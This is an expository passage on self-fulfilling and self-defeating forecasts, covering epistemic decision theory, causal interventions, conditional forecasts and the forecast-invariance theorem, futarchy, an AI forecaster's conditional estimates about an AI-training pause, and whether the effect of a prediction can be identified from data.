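Philosophers have had much the same argument about beliefs. Epistemic decision theory asks which credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1, a rational person should have if the goal is accuracy. Early versions assumed that the probability of the facts doesn't depend on the credences, much as McCarthy assumed that the weatherman can't influence the rain. In 2013 Hilary Greaves dropped this assumption and described several cases that are problems for the theory. Konek and Levinstein work through three of them in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*.

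In the first case, Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is x. In the second, Alice hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who prefers unconfident people. If her credence that she will get it is x, her chance is 1 − x. The response functions are f(x) = x and f(x) = 1 − x, where x is a private belief instead of a published forecast.

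The Brier score in this literature is the squared error itself, so lower is better. Bob's expected score is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x),

and Alice's is

(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x·x² = 1 − 3x + 3x².

| Credence | Bob's chance | Bob's expected score | Alice's chance | Alice's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
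| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For Alice, 0.5 is the only credence that matches her chance, and it also has the lowest expected score. Greaves thought it was the only rational one. Bob's case is harder because all of his credences match his chances, so none is a more correct forecast than another. But with a credence of 0 or 1 he is certain to be exactly right, while with 0.5 he is certain to be off by half. Greaves asked whether every credence is permissible here, or only 0 and 1.

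### When someone has predicted the belief

Greaves also constructed an epistemic version of Newcomb's problem, in which belief and outcome correlate although neither affects the other. In the original problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars into a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it contains the million, but can't cause the money to be there.

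According to the philosopher James Joyce, whose account Konek and Levinstein restate, both standard responses say we should evaluate an act on the supposition that we perform it, but they disagree about which kind of supposition to use. For example, if Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did, but it doesn't follow that if Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have. Evidential decision theory uses the first kind of supposition, which corresponds to P(Y | F), and causal decision theory uses the second, which corresponds to P(Y | do(F)).

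Suppose that a psychologist studied Bob's character yesterday, predicted his credence in some event, and set the chance of the event to the predicted value. She is almost never wrong. Bob's credence affects nothing, but the event still happens for people with a credence of 1 and doesn't happen for people with a credence of 0. The evidential theory therefore gives the same scores as for the leap and recommends an extreme credence. On the causal theory, the chance is already fixed. If it is 0.6, the expected score of a credence y is (y − 0.6)² + 0.24, which is 0.24 when y is 0.6 and 0.4 when y is 1.

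A forecasting agency can face a similar problem if officials know its habits so well that they guess its next forecast and impose restrictions the day before it comes out. Forecasts and infections will then correlate, but changing the forecast on the day would not affect infections, and do(F) gives this result. The evidential theorist still has a point, because publicly adopting a different forecasting rule would change the officials' guesses and therefore the restrictions. We can express this causally as an intervention on the rule, do(θ), which comes before the guess. Much of the disagreement in such cases is about whether the forecaster is choosing today's forecast or the rule that produces it.

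### Judging a belief or the act of adopting it

In Greaves's most difficult case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If Emily fully believes what she sees, each of the ten will come out with probability 0.5. If she manages to have credence 0 instead, all ten are certain to come out, so she can predict them perfectly.

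Konek and Levinstein add up the expected squared errors over the eleven propositions, assuming that Emily's other credences match the chances. The total is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is 2.5 if she fully believes what she sees (x = 1) and 1 if she fully disbelieves it (x = 0). If people should maximise accuracy, it therefore seems that Emily should believe something obviously false in order to be more accurate about the other ten propositions. Greaves concluded that a causal version of epistemic decision theory dealt well with most of the cases she considered, but that no version gave the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's.

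Konek and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses a state of belief with the act of adopting it. An act is good if it changes the world in the way we want, while a belief is good if it fits the world as it is. Konek and Levinstein borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If he buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her record.

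We include the effect on the chances when we evaluate the act of adopting a credence. But when we evaluate the state of having a credence, we hold fixed the chances that come with the person's actual credence and ask which credence fits them best.

| Case | Best act, if only accuracy matters | Credences that fit the chances they lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's leap | adopt 0 or 1 | all |
| Alice's promotion | adopt 0.5 | only 0.5 |
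| Emily's belief about the child she sees | adopt 0 | only 1 |

Emily does best by taking the bribe, but she then has a belief she can see is false. Konek and Levinstein hold that epistemic rationality concerns the belief state a person is in, so she is irrational if she ends up with that belief.

Konek and Levinstein's view gives Alice limited guidance. If her credence is 0.8, her chance is 0.2, so she should prefer to have a credence of 0.2. But if she had that credence, her chance would become 0.8 and she would prefer her old one. Konek and Levinstein accept that which credence looks best depends on her current credence, so they don't think accuracy alone straightforwardly recommends 0.5.

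In *Accuracy and the Imps*, James Joyce and Brian Weatherson respond to the bribe more directly. They start with the Brier score, as Greaves did, but object that she counted too few propositions. If Emily falsely believes that there is no child in front of her and correctly believes that the first summerhouse child will come out, she is also committed to their conjunction, which is false. Once we count all such propositions, accepting the bribe no longer makes her more accurate.

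We can check this by averaging Emily's squared error over every proposition that can be built from the original eleven. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of one complete description of the garden, and it is wrong. Exactly half of all propositions are true on one of the two descriptions (hers and the actual one) and false on the other, so her average error is 0.5. If she believes her eyes and treats the ten children as independent coin tosses, it is just under 0.25. The full bribe therefore makes her clearly less accurate overall. However, a credence of about 0.4 in the child she sees gives an expected average of 0.2485, against 0.2498 for a credence of 1, so a partial bribe still improves her expected accuracy very slightly. Konek and Levinstein also point out that for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a case in which taking the bribe gives the best score. Counting more propositions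 therefore weakens Greaves's example but doesn't solve the general problem, which the distinction between states and acts does more to address.

That distinction applies well to forecasts. Under the definition F = P(Y | do(F)), we intervene to find the world that results from publishing F, then check whether F fits that world. The definition doesn't select the forecast that would lead to the smallest error. In a forecasting version of Bob's case, with a bank run in place of the chasm, any number he published would be correct.

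The analogy is imperfect because people can't simply decide what to believe, as Konek and Levinstein acknowledge, whereas an agency can publish any number it likes. A forecaster who wants a good score can therefore choose a report for its effects more easily than Emily can choose her beliefs that way. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Greaves's examples of knowingly incorrect beliefs all involve several propositions at once (eleven in Emily's case), and they show that the incentive to be knowingly incorrect also arises with a single yes/no forecast.

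### Intervening as a kind of conditioning

Some philosophers and statisticians think that we don't need a separate operator for interventions. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, the philosopher Franz Huber argues that the probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities. If we observe a forecast of 0.9, we learn that F = 0.9, and if we intervene to set the forecast to 0.9, we also learn that somebody set it. Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence requires us to condition on everything we have learned, including the intervention if there was one.

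Huber gives two ways to carry this out. One is to condition on the forecast together with its direct causes, and then average over those causes using their original probabilities. For the forecaster who sees X, this gives

P(Y = 1 | do(F = 0.9)) = ½ P(Y = 1 | F = 0.9, X = 1) + ½ P(Y = 1 | F = 0.9, X = 0).

The right-hand side contains only conditional probabilities, but to write it down we had to know that X is the only direct cause of F.

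The other way, which needs no graph, is to condition on F and all the exogenous variables (those that no equation in the model determines), then average over the exogenous variables. In a model without loops, these variables and the intervention determine every other variable, so the same formula works whatever the equations are. Huber concludes that "causal inference is possible without assuming a causal model", apart from the division of variables into exogenous and endogenous.

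This exception is important because calling X exogenous and F endogenous is already a causal claim. It rules out that the forecast determines X. The exogenous variables also include the noise behind Y, so someone with data on all of them would know everything, apart from the forecast, that decides whether an epidemic breaks out, and would hardly need to infer anything. In practice the first formula is more useful, at least for software whose inputs we can list.

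Both formulas have a problem with good forecasters. Ours never publishes 0.9 when X is 0, so the last term in the equation is 0/0. Huber recognises that such conditional probabilities may be undefined, and assumes that whatever solves the problem elsewhere also solves it here. One solution is to let the forecaster make occasional mistakes. If she publishes the wrong number 1% of the time, whatever X is, then P(Y = 1 | F = 0.9, X = 0) is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.5, while P(Y = 1 | F = 0.9) is 0.892.

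A companion note by Huber, *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, deals with the difficulty by changing the starting point. The word "imaging" comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In the original example there are two kinds of cases, each with probability ½:

- X is 1 and the forecast is 0.9.
- X is 0 and the forecast is 0.1.

Conditioning on a forecast of 0.9 discards the cases with X = 0, so we become certain that X = 1. Imaging instead moves the probability of those cases to cases that are the same except that the forecast is 0.9 and everything downstream of it has changed accordingly. So X is still 1 with probability ½, as it is after an intervention.

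Huber turns imaging into conditioning by starting with a wider probability measure that gives every conceivable case a positive probability, including cases that break the model's equations. Conditioning on the cases that obey all the equations gives the ordinary distribution, while conditioning on those that obey the equations after F's equation is replaced with F := 0.9 gives the distribution after the intervention.

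Positive probabilities alone don't guarantee this second result. Suppose that, among cases in which Y follows its equation, the wider measure gives 0.49 to X = 1 with a forecast of 0.9, and 0.01 to X = 0 with that forecast. Conditioning on the forecast then makes X = 1 98% likely and gives Y a probability of 0.884, which is close to the observational answer. We get 0.5 only if the wider measure gives both combinations the same probability, so that a forecast of 0.9 carries no information about X. The do-operator makes the forecast independent of X by deleting the arrow from X to F. In Huber's method, we have to build this independence into the measure, and we can define the set of cases we condition on only relative to a causal model.

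Huber takes the identity to show that at least one version of causal decision theory is a form of evidential decision theory that uses all the evidence. On this view, a forecaster choosing a number should condition on the fact that she is the one choosing it. But she needs the same causal knowledge as before to work out what follows from that fact.

### A variable for the regime

The statistician Philip Dawid avoids the do operator by adding a variable, σ, that records where the forecast came from. It is "idle" if the forecaster works as usual and f if somebody sets the forecast to f. P(Y | do(F = f)) then becomes P(Y | σ = f), and the ordinary rules of conditional independence apply. Like the release indicator in the earlier model of decision support systems, σ has no probability distribution, because it describes what somebody decides to do.

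P(Y | F) and P(Y | do(F)) agree if Y is independent of σ given F. The probability of Y after a forecast of 0.9 is then the same whether the forecaster arrived at 0.9 in the usual way or somebody imposed it. This independence fails in the original example, where that probability is 0.9 in the idle regime and 0.5 under the intervention. But Y is independent of σ in that example given both F and X, because Y depends only on X. If imposing a forecast also doesn't change the distribution of X, we can calculate the effect of an intervention from what happens in the idle regime, as long as each combination of F and X that we need sometimes occurs there.

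Dawid's approach therefore requires us to say which probabilities stay the same across regimes, while each missing arrow in a causal graph encodes many such assumptions at once. Stating them separately is more work, but makes it easier to drop one that is wrong. If officials ignore a forecast because they know somebody planted it, we draw an arrow from σ to their decision A, and the forecast then has a different effect in each regime. An agency that has only published its own forecasts has no data to test whether that arrow is needed.

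## Whether conditional forecasts restore a correct answer

The epidemic agency has no correct single forecast because officials impose restrictions after a high number and do nothing after a low one. It can avoid this problem by publishing the probability of many infections both without restrictions (0.8) and with them (0.25). Both numbers stay correct whether officials choose the response with the lower probability, choose the one with the higher probability, or toss a coin, because their choice only determines which number applies.

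A conditional forecast gives one forecast of the outcome Y for each value of a response variable A. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Hudson explains why this can restore a correct answer when A is an action that somebody takes in response to the prediction. The prediction affects the outcome through the action, so conditioning on the action "removes the performative aspect".

Boeken and colleagues use climate projections as a real example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, publishes projections of global average temperature for several emission scenarios. A single temperature forecast could defeat itself, because an alarming number might lead governments to cut emissions. A projection for a high-emission scenario doesn't have this problem, because if governments cut emissions, the world follows a different scenario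 and the projection may still be right. The Imperial College figure for Britain without social distancing was likewise one part of a conditional forecast.

The pair of numbers is an answer to a different question from the agency's original one, though. A hospital manager can't use it to decide how many beds to prepare unless she also knows how officials will respond. If they always choose the response with the lower number, she can conclude that the probability is 0.25. The agency could publish this as a third number, as long as officials ignored it. But if they imposed restrictions only when the third number exceeded 0.5, it would have no correct value, just like the original forecast.

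### Forecasts for responses that never happen

Boeken and colleagues use causal models with three variables to say when a conditional forecast is correct. F is now the whole conditional forecast, which in the epidemic example is a pair of numbers (f₀, f₁) for no restrictions and restrictions. The class contains every model with discrete A whose latent projection onto F, A and Y has no edges besides F → A, A → Y and F → Y, so no two of these variables have a hidden common cause. The direct arrow F → Y represents any influence of the forecast that bypasses the response. Because A is discrete, the possible responses form a list.

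Some responses may never occur after a given forecast, and Boeken and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of correctness:

- A forecast is observationally correct if F(Y | A = a) = P(Y | A = a, do(F)) for every response a that has positive probability after the forecast.
- It is counterfactually correct if the same equation holds for every response that has probability zero after the forecast.

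A correct forecast meets both conditions. If a response a never occurs, P(Y | A = a, do(F)) would be 0/0. Boeken and colleagues therefore define it as P(Y | do(A = a), do(F)), the distribution of the outcome if somebody imposed that response.

Suppose officials always choose the response with the lower forecast. The table shows four pairs that the agency might publish.

| Published pair (f₀, f₁) | Officials' response | Probability of many infections | Observationally correct? | Counterfactually correct? |
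|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.25) | restrictions | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| (0.6, 0.25) | restrictions | 0.25 | yes | no |
| (0.8, 0.9) | none | 0.8 | yes | no |
| (0.2, 0.25) | none | 0.8 | no | yes |

The pair (0.8, 0.9) is the most harmful kind of error. The agency wrongly claims that restrictions would make the epidemic worse, officials believe it and do nothing, and many infections then occur with exactly the probability it published. No one could detect the mistake from records of forecasts and outcomes, because officials never try restrictions. Whether an agency could gain from publishing such a pair depends on how its clients pay it.

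This difficulty disappears if each response has some chance of occurring no matter what the agency publishes. Every number in the forecast then applies in some seasons, so an observationally correct forecast is also fully correct.

### Forecast-invariance

The epidemic pair works because the effect of restrictions doesn't depend on what the agency published. Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance and define it by

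P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

If it holds, P(Y | A) is the only correct conditional forecast. The agency can find it without solving a fixed-point problem or knowing how officials will react. By contrast, the agency could calculate the correct single forecast of 0.516 under the gradual policy only because it knew that policy.

A correct conditional forecast can exist without forecast-invariance. In the earlier example where a high forecast also persuades some people to stay at home, the probability becomes 0.8 − 0.3f₀ without restrictions and stays at 0.25 with them. The agency again has to find a fixed point, this time by solving f₀ = 0.8 − 0.3f₀. The solution is 0.615, so the pair (0.615, 0.25) is correct.

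The agency would not find a correct forecast if people reacted more abruptly. Suppose they stay at home only if the published f₀ exceeds 0.7, and that this lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5. No value of f₀ is then correct. The closest the agency can get is 0.7, which is off by 0.1.

Both versions have the same graph, with the chain F → A → Y and a direct arrow F → Y. An agency that knows only the graph can't tell which version it faces.

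### When the graph guarantees a correct forecast

The main theorem of Boeken and colleagues identifies the graphs that do guarantee a correct conditional forecast. Take a graph G in their class. A model is compatible with G if it satisfies every independence that d-separation in G implies. The following four statements are then equivalent:

1. Every model compatible with G has an observationally correct forecast of Y given A.
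2. Every model compatible with G has a correct forecast of Y given A.
3. Y given A is forecast-invariant in every model compatible with G.
4. A d-separates F from Y in G.

If A doesn't d-separate F from Y, some model compatible with the graph has no correct forecast, so the graph alone doesn't guarantee one. A particular model may still have a correct forecast, as the example with 0.615 showed. It may even be forecast-invariant, if the forecast affects the outcome along two paths whose effects cancel exactly.

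The proof goes from statement 4 to 3, 2, 1 and back to 4.

**From 4 to 3.** This step uses the do-calculus, a set of three rules for simplifying expressions that contain interventions. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, gives the third rule as

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w),

which holds if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in an altered graph. To alter the graph, we delete every arrow into X, and then every arrow into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W. (An ancestor of W is a variable from which we can reach W by following arrows.) Here Z is the forecast F, W is the response A, and there is no X. The rule therefore lets us remove do(F) from P(Y | A, do(F)) when A d-separates F from Y, and the result is forecast-invariance.

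The condition about ancestors has no effect in this class, because no arrows point into F. But it matters when the forecast depends on data. Suppose the agency publishes high numbers when hospitals are filling up, and officials follow the forecast. Restrictions are then a sign of full hospitals, but they would not be if somebody had set the forecast by intervention. So P(Y | A) and P(Y | A, do(F)) differ, even if the forecast affects infections only through restrictions. The rule keeps the arrow from hospitals to F because F is an ancestor of A. If we deleted that arrow before checking for d-separation, we would miss the difference.

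Statement 3 implies statement 2 because P(Y | A) is a correct forecast if Y given A is forecast-invariant. Statement 2 implies statement 1 because every correct forecast is observationally correct by definition.

**From 1 to 4.** Boeken and colleagues prove this step by assuming that A does not d-separate F from Y and constructing a model without an observationally correct forecast. Since the class has no hidden common causes, there must be a path F → V₁ → … → Vₙ → Y that avoids A. Along this path they rebuild their self-defeating counterexample with two different outcome distributions, P₀ and P₁:

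- V₁ is 0 if the forecast for at least one response equals P₁, and 1 otherwise.
- Each later V copies the one before it.
- Y follows P₀ if Vₙ is 0, and P₁ if Vₙ is 1.
- All other variables, including A, are independent noise.

If the forecast contains P₁ for any response, Y follows P₀, so that part of the forecast is wrong. If it doesn't contain P₁, Y follows P₁ and every part is wrong. (We also have to give every response a positive probability. Otherwise the forecaster could assign P₁ to a response that never happens and P₀ to all others, and be observationally correct.)

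In this model officials ignore the forecast. The graph allows this because an arrow means only that one variable may influence another. Boeken and colleagues note that one can easily change the construction so that A is the best action according to the forecast.

A more serious objection is that nobody reacts to one exact distribution and to nothing close to it. In the constructed model, a forecaster could publish something extremely close to P₁ and be almost right. However, the version in which people stay at home once f₀ exceeds 0.7 has the same graph, and every forecast in it has an error of at least 0.1. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on such an artificial reaction, but it does depend on outcome probabilities that jump as the forecast changes. If there are finitely many responses and outcomes, and P(Y | do(A), do(F)) changes continuously with the forecast, Brouwer's theorem guarantees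 a correct conditional forecast whether or not A separates F from Y. This is true even if officials follow a sharp threshold, because their policy doesn't affect P(Y | do(A), do(F)).

### Several responses at once

One variable is often not enough to block every path. If the forecast leads officials to close schools and separately leads people to wear masks, the agency has to predict infections for each combination of closures and mask-wearing. Boeken and colleagues allow A to be a set of variables, which they merge into one before checking whether the model belongs to their class. The merged variable has every edge that connected its members to the rest of the graph.

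Merging can hide the fact that a set of variables separates F from Y. Suppose the agency predicts infections for each combination of restrictions and early hospital admissions. The forecast affects restrictions but not admissions. Admissions and later infections have a hidden common cause, the strain of the virus. Once we know both restrictions and admissions, the forecast carries no further information about infections:

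- The path from the forecast through restrictions to infections is blocked at restrictions.
- Admissions are not downstream of the forecast, so the hidden common cause doesn't connect the forecast to infections.

After merging, the graph is F → A → Y with an edge A ↔ Y, because the merged variable inherits the hidden common cause from admissions. The path F → A ↔ Y has a collider at A, and conditioning on A opens it. The merged graph therefore has no d-separation, although the original graph has one. Boeken and colleagues point out the same difference in an example with three response variables, and note that testing the original graph is a stronger test than testing the merged one.

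The merged graph in such an example lies outside their class, because the class doesn't allow A ↔ Y. In an April 2026 talk, Boeken therefore wrote into the theorem the condition that the graph contains only edges from the permitted three after merging all the variables in A.

The useful half of the theorem, that separation is sufficient, holds without the condition because the third rule of the do-calculus applies to the original graph. Forecasting infections for each combination of restrictions and admissions is therefore forecast-invariant, even though the merged graph is outside the class. The condition is needed to show that separation is necessary. Suppose a hidden common cause affects both F and Y, and the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Then A doesn't d-separate F from Y, but P(Y | do(F)) is the same for every forecast, so a correct forecast exists in every compatible model.

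The definition of counterfactual correctness is also a problem for responses that never occur. It uses P(Y | do(A = a), do(F)), which sets hospital admissions by intervention, and this is not the same as observing them. Sending healthy people to hospital wouldn't change the strain of the virus. An agency that wants to predict infections from admissions therefore needs a different definition for these responses.

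### When the response reveals hidden information

Hidden common causes can be a much bigger problem when the forecast affects the variable they act on. In the following example, officials have a private warning sign U, such as an unpublished hospital survey, which is equally likely to be 1 (alarming) or 0. They impose restrictions if U = 1 or if f₁, the agency's forecast for a season with restrictions, exceeds 0.5. With restrictions, the probability of many infections is 0.6 if U = 1 and 0.2 if U = 0.

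| Published f₁ | When officials impose restrictions | Restricted seasons with an alarming sign | P(Y = 1 \| A = 1, do(F)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | always | half | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or below | only if U = 1 | all | 0.6 |

If the agency publishes more than 0.5, the true probability is 0.4, and if it publishes 0.5 or less, the true probability is 0.6. So no f₁ is correct. The forecast can't be observationally correct either, because restrictions have a positive probability whatever the agency publishes.

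The forecast affects infections only through restrictions. In a restricted season with an alarming sign, the probability is 0.6 whatever the agency published. But the forecast changes what can be inferred from the restrictions. After a low forecast, officials impose them only because of the sign, so restrictions indicate a bad season. After a high forecast, officials impose them with or without the sign, so restrictions provide no information about how bad the season will be.

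In the graph, A is a collider on the path F → A ← U → Y. The path is blocked until we condition on A, as a conditional forecast does. Removing U by latent projection leaves an edge A ↔ Y, so this model is outside the class and doesn't contradict the theorem. A model with the same edges was admissible for single forecasts, so conditional forecasts need an assumption that single forecasts don't.

If the agency knew about the sign, it could publish a forecast for each combination of restrictions and sign. The probabilities for restricted seasons would be 0.6 and 0.2, and they would be correct whatever officials did. But officials may have many such signs, and with ten yes/no signs the agency would need 1,024 forecasts for each response.

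Alternatively, the agency could publish the probability of many infections if somebody imposed restrictions regardless of the sign. This is P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.4, and it doesn't depend on the forecast. However, after a forecast of 0.4, officials impose restrictions only when the sign is alarming, and many infections follow in 60% of those seasons. The forecast would be correct about the effect of restrictions but wouldn't match the recorded frequency of many infections when restrictions were imposed. A hospital manager who hears that restrictions are coming should also expect a 60% chance of many infections.

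### Markets that bet on decisions

The same problem arises in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In a conditional market, the organisers cancel all bets unless a particular decision is made, so the price estimates the probability of the event given that decision. Some people have proposed that governments choose policies by comparing such prices, a system called futarchy.

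*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives a numerical example about the 2016 US presidential election. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and in two of them North Korea launches a nuclear attack on the United States, whoever wins the election. Clinton wins in three of the seven states and Jeb Bush in the other four, with one attack state in each group. A conditional market would therefore estimate the risk of an attack at 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush. But if somebody intervened to make either candidate win, the risk would be 2/7. The conditional estimates differ because the election result and the attack have a common cause, which is whether Kim Jong-un remains in power.

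The post suggests that the government could avoid the problem by committing in advance to follow only the market. A similar commitment would work for the epidemic agency. If officials ignored their private sign and imposed restrictions only when f₁ exceeded 0.5, restrictions would no longer be evidence about the season. The agency could then correctly publish f₁ = 0.4, but because this is below the threshold, officials would never impose restrictions and nobody could check the number.

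Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that this commitment is not enough for a market, because the price depends on what other traders know. Suppose a market will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. You are sure that the first coin lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that the second always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails, and other traders may find out which. A bet on the second coin is worth more to you. If that coin always lands tails, the other traders will probably find out, its price will fall and you will get your money back. If the market flips it, it probably always lands heads, so the probability of heads given a flip is well above 59%, although it would be 59% if somebody simply decided to flip the coin.

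One commenter objected that this argument works only for bids that don't determine which coin the market flips. On this view, prices can be misleading for options the market is unlikely to choose, but the market may still choose the best one. That makes the problem less serious for someone who only wants a decision, but it doesn't make the prices reliable forecasts of what each decision would cause.

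The disagreement about commitment arises because one case has a single forecaster and the other has many. The agency knows what its own forecast is based on, so a policy that depends only on that forecast gives it no further information. A trader doesn't know what the final price will be based on, so a decision that depends on that price can carry information the trader lacks.

### An AI forecast about AI legislation

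FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* has an example in which the condition is so unlikely that assuming it greatly changes the forecast. The company, which sells AI forecasting, asked Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 for the probability that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model gave about 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause on training frontier AI models before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it didn't.

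The model's forecast put the probability of legislation for a pause at only 1.5%. According to the model's reasoning, Congress and the president would pass it only after a shock severe enough to overturn their existing views, and the same shock would make large damages likely. A policymaker might instead conclude that the pause itself makes a disaster almost eight times as likely. FutureSearch considers the conditional forecast well reasoned and blames the question for the misleading answer.

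The two percentages are even compatible with a pause that reduces the risk. The following numbers are invented, except for the 1.5% and 62%.

| Situation | Probability | Probability of $1 billion in damage |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, followed by a pause | 1.5% | 62% |
| Shock, no pause | 3.5% | 80% |
| No shock, no pause | 95% | 5.3% |

Averaging the last two rows gives an 8% probability of damage in a world without a pause, which matches the model's forecast. After a shock, however, the pause lowers the risk from 80% to 62%. Suppose it would also lower the risk from 5.3% to 4% if there were no shock. Then the probability of damage would be about 7% if somebody imposed a pause, compared with 9% if somebody prevented one. The conditional forecasts are instead higher with a pause (62%) than without one (8%).

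The example doesn't require the forecast to influence anyone, and 62% could be accurate as long as nobody acts on it. The forecast becomes wrong if legislators start basing their decision on such forecasts. A pause that they passed because of a forecast would no longer indicate a shock, just as restrictions that officials imposed because of a high f₁ no longer indicated an alarming sign.

FutureSearch tries to solve this by changing the instructions. It tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision maker and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. In the notation used here, this asks for P(Y | do(A)) instead of P(Y | A), but the method uses no causal graph. FutureSearch says that it requires four conditions:

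- A specific person makes the decision.
- This person gives the forecaster the relevant context.
- The decision will happen soon.
- The decision is hard to reverse.

These conditions are sensible because they reduce how much the forecaster can infer from the decision. If the decision maker has shared everything she knows, her choice reveals little that the forecaster hasn't already taken into account. Grantmaking, FutureSearch's main application, fits these conditions well. A law that needs a majority in Congress doesn't have a single decider, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed the legislation example.

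There is still little evidence that the method works. FutureSearch bases its confidence on the forecaster's track record and on reading its reasoning. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that the forecaster is right about the effects of decisions, which can't be checked directly because only one option ever happens. The instructions may well stop the forecaster from treating a grant as a sign of something else, but it could still misestimate the grant's effect.

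### Whether a response variable can capture everything

Boeken and colleagues write that forecast-invariance "may be hard to motivate" in practice. To justify it with a graph, an agency has to list every way the forecast could affect the outcome and define A to cover them all.

The agency may include a response but define it too coarsely. Suppose restrictions can be mild, with a 0.4 probability of many infections, or strict, with a probability of 0.1. Officials make them strict if f₁ exceeds 0.25. If f₁ is the agency's only forecast for restrictions, a value above 0.25 makes the probability 0.1 and any other value makes it 0.4, so no value is correct. Severity lies on a path from F to Y that A doesn't block. The agency can solve the problem by publishing three forecasts, 0.8 for no restrictions, 0.4 for mild ones and 0.1 for strict ones, but to do this it has to know that severity depends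 on the forecast.

More detailed conditions make separation more plausible and the forecast less useful. For example, the agency could predict infections for each possible number of daily contacts per person, which would account for both official restrictions and private caution. But few readers would know how many daily contacts people would have in the coming season.

Climate projections have a stronger case, because a temperature forecast could affect the temperature mainly through greenhouse gas emissions. But an alarming projection might also lead governments to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would cool the planet without changing emissions. A projection for a high-emission scenario would then be too high even if the world followed that scenario. The IPCC could add such spraying to its scenarios. However, the theorem also assumes a discrete list of responses,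 whereas emissions are continuous and their actual path will probably lie between the published scenarios. Boeken and colleagues would like to extend the theorem to continuous responses.

Forecasters who can't find a suitable A may do better to shorten the time horizon. Boeken and colleagues mention a 2021 study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland by Bracher and colleagues, which used ordinary single forecasts but only over periods so short that new public health measures would have little effect on the numbers. Many of the infections behind next week's case counts have already happened, so a forecast published today can't do much to change those counts. A short horizon therefore makes the forecast nearly non-performative, but it rules out warnings months in advance, which would give officials the most time to act.

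## Whether the effect of a forecast can be learned from data

A causal model gives the probability of the outcome after every possible forecast, including forecasts that nobody has issued. An agency's records contain only what happened after the forecasts it published. So P(Y | do(F)) can have an exact definition even if the agency cannot find out its value. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out the same problem for prediction rules. We can observe the distribution that a rule induces only after deploying it, and we generally cannot learn from one rule's data how another would perform.

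A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The effect of a forecast is therefore not identifiable if two models satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution of data but different effects. Collecting more data won't show which of the two models is right.

### One prediction for each set of features

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ask when we can identify

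E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome g(x, ŷ) that a lender needs to know to predict the effect of a new rule. The data consist of each person's features, prediction and outcome, all from a period when one rule was in use. Hidden confounding isn't the obstacle, because in their graph the features X are the only common cause of the prediction and the outcome.

The effect of a forecast is hard to learn from data because software usually gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. In the earlier loan example, applicants with a certain income all received a predicted risk of 0.3, and 25% of them defaulted. We set their default rate to 0.1 + 0.5ŷ, but the lender doesn't know this, and other functions fit its records equally well.

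| Default rate after prediction ŷ | At ŷ = 0.3 (in the records) | At ŷ = 0.2 (never issued) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.5ŷ | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 − 0.5ŷ | 0.25 | 0.3 |

A lower prediction would reduce defaults, leave them unchanged or increase them, depending on which row is true. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if predictions affect outcomes and we assume nothing more, data collected under any deterministic rule f cannot determine what that effect is. The function h(x, ŷ) = g(x, f(x)) does not depend on the prediction ŷ, but it matches g for everyone in the data, because everyone with features x received f(x). The two functions differ when a new rule gives those people a prediction with a different effect.

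The lender could also leave predictions out and estimate defaults from income alone. Suppose the outcome is g₁(X) + αŶ plus noise. A model that fits the data from the old rule perfectly is then off by α(f_new(x) − f(x)) under the new one. Its mean squared error rises by

α² E[(f_new(X) − f(X))²].

For the loan applicants, α is 0.5 and the prediction falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so the estimated default rate is off by 0.05, a squared error of 0.0025. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form for any error function whose curvature lies between two positive constants. The extra error is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two rules give the same predictions.

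### A linear example

Assumptions about the shape of the outcome equation can make the effect identifiable. In an example by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the outcome depends on a single feature x and the prediction ŷ through

Y = αx + βŷ,

apart from noise, and the rule is f(x) = γx² + ξx. The analyst knows the rule and knows that the outcome equation is linear, but doesn't know α or β. Substituting the rule into the equation gives the relationship that the data show:

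Y = (α + βξ)x + βγx².

Any other pair of values α′ and β′ has to produce the same two coefficients, so

α′ + β′ξ = α + βξ and β′γ = βγ.

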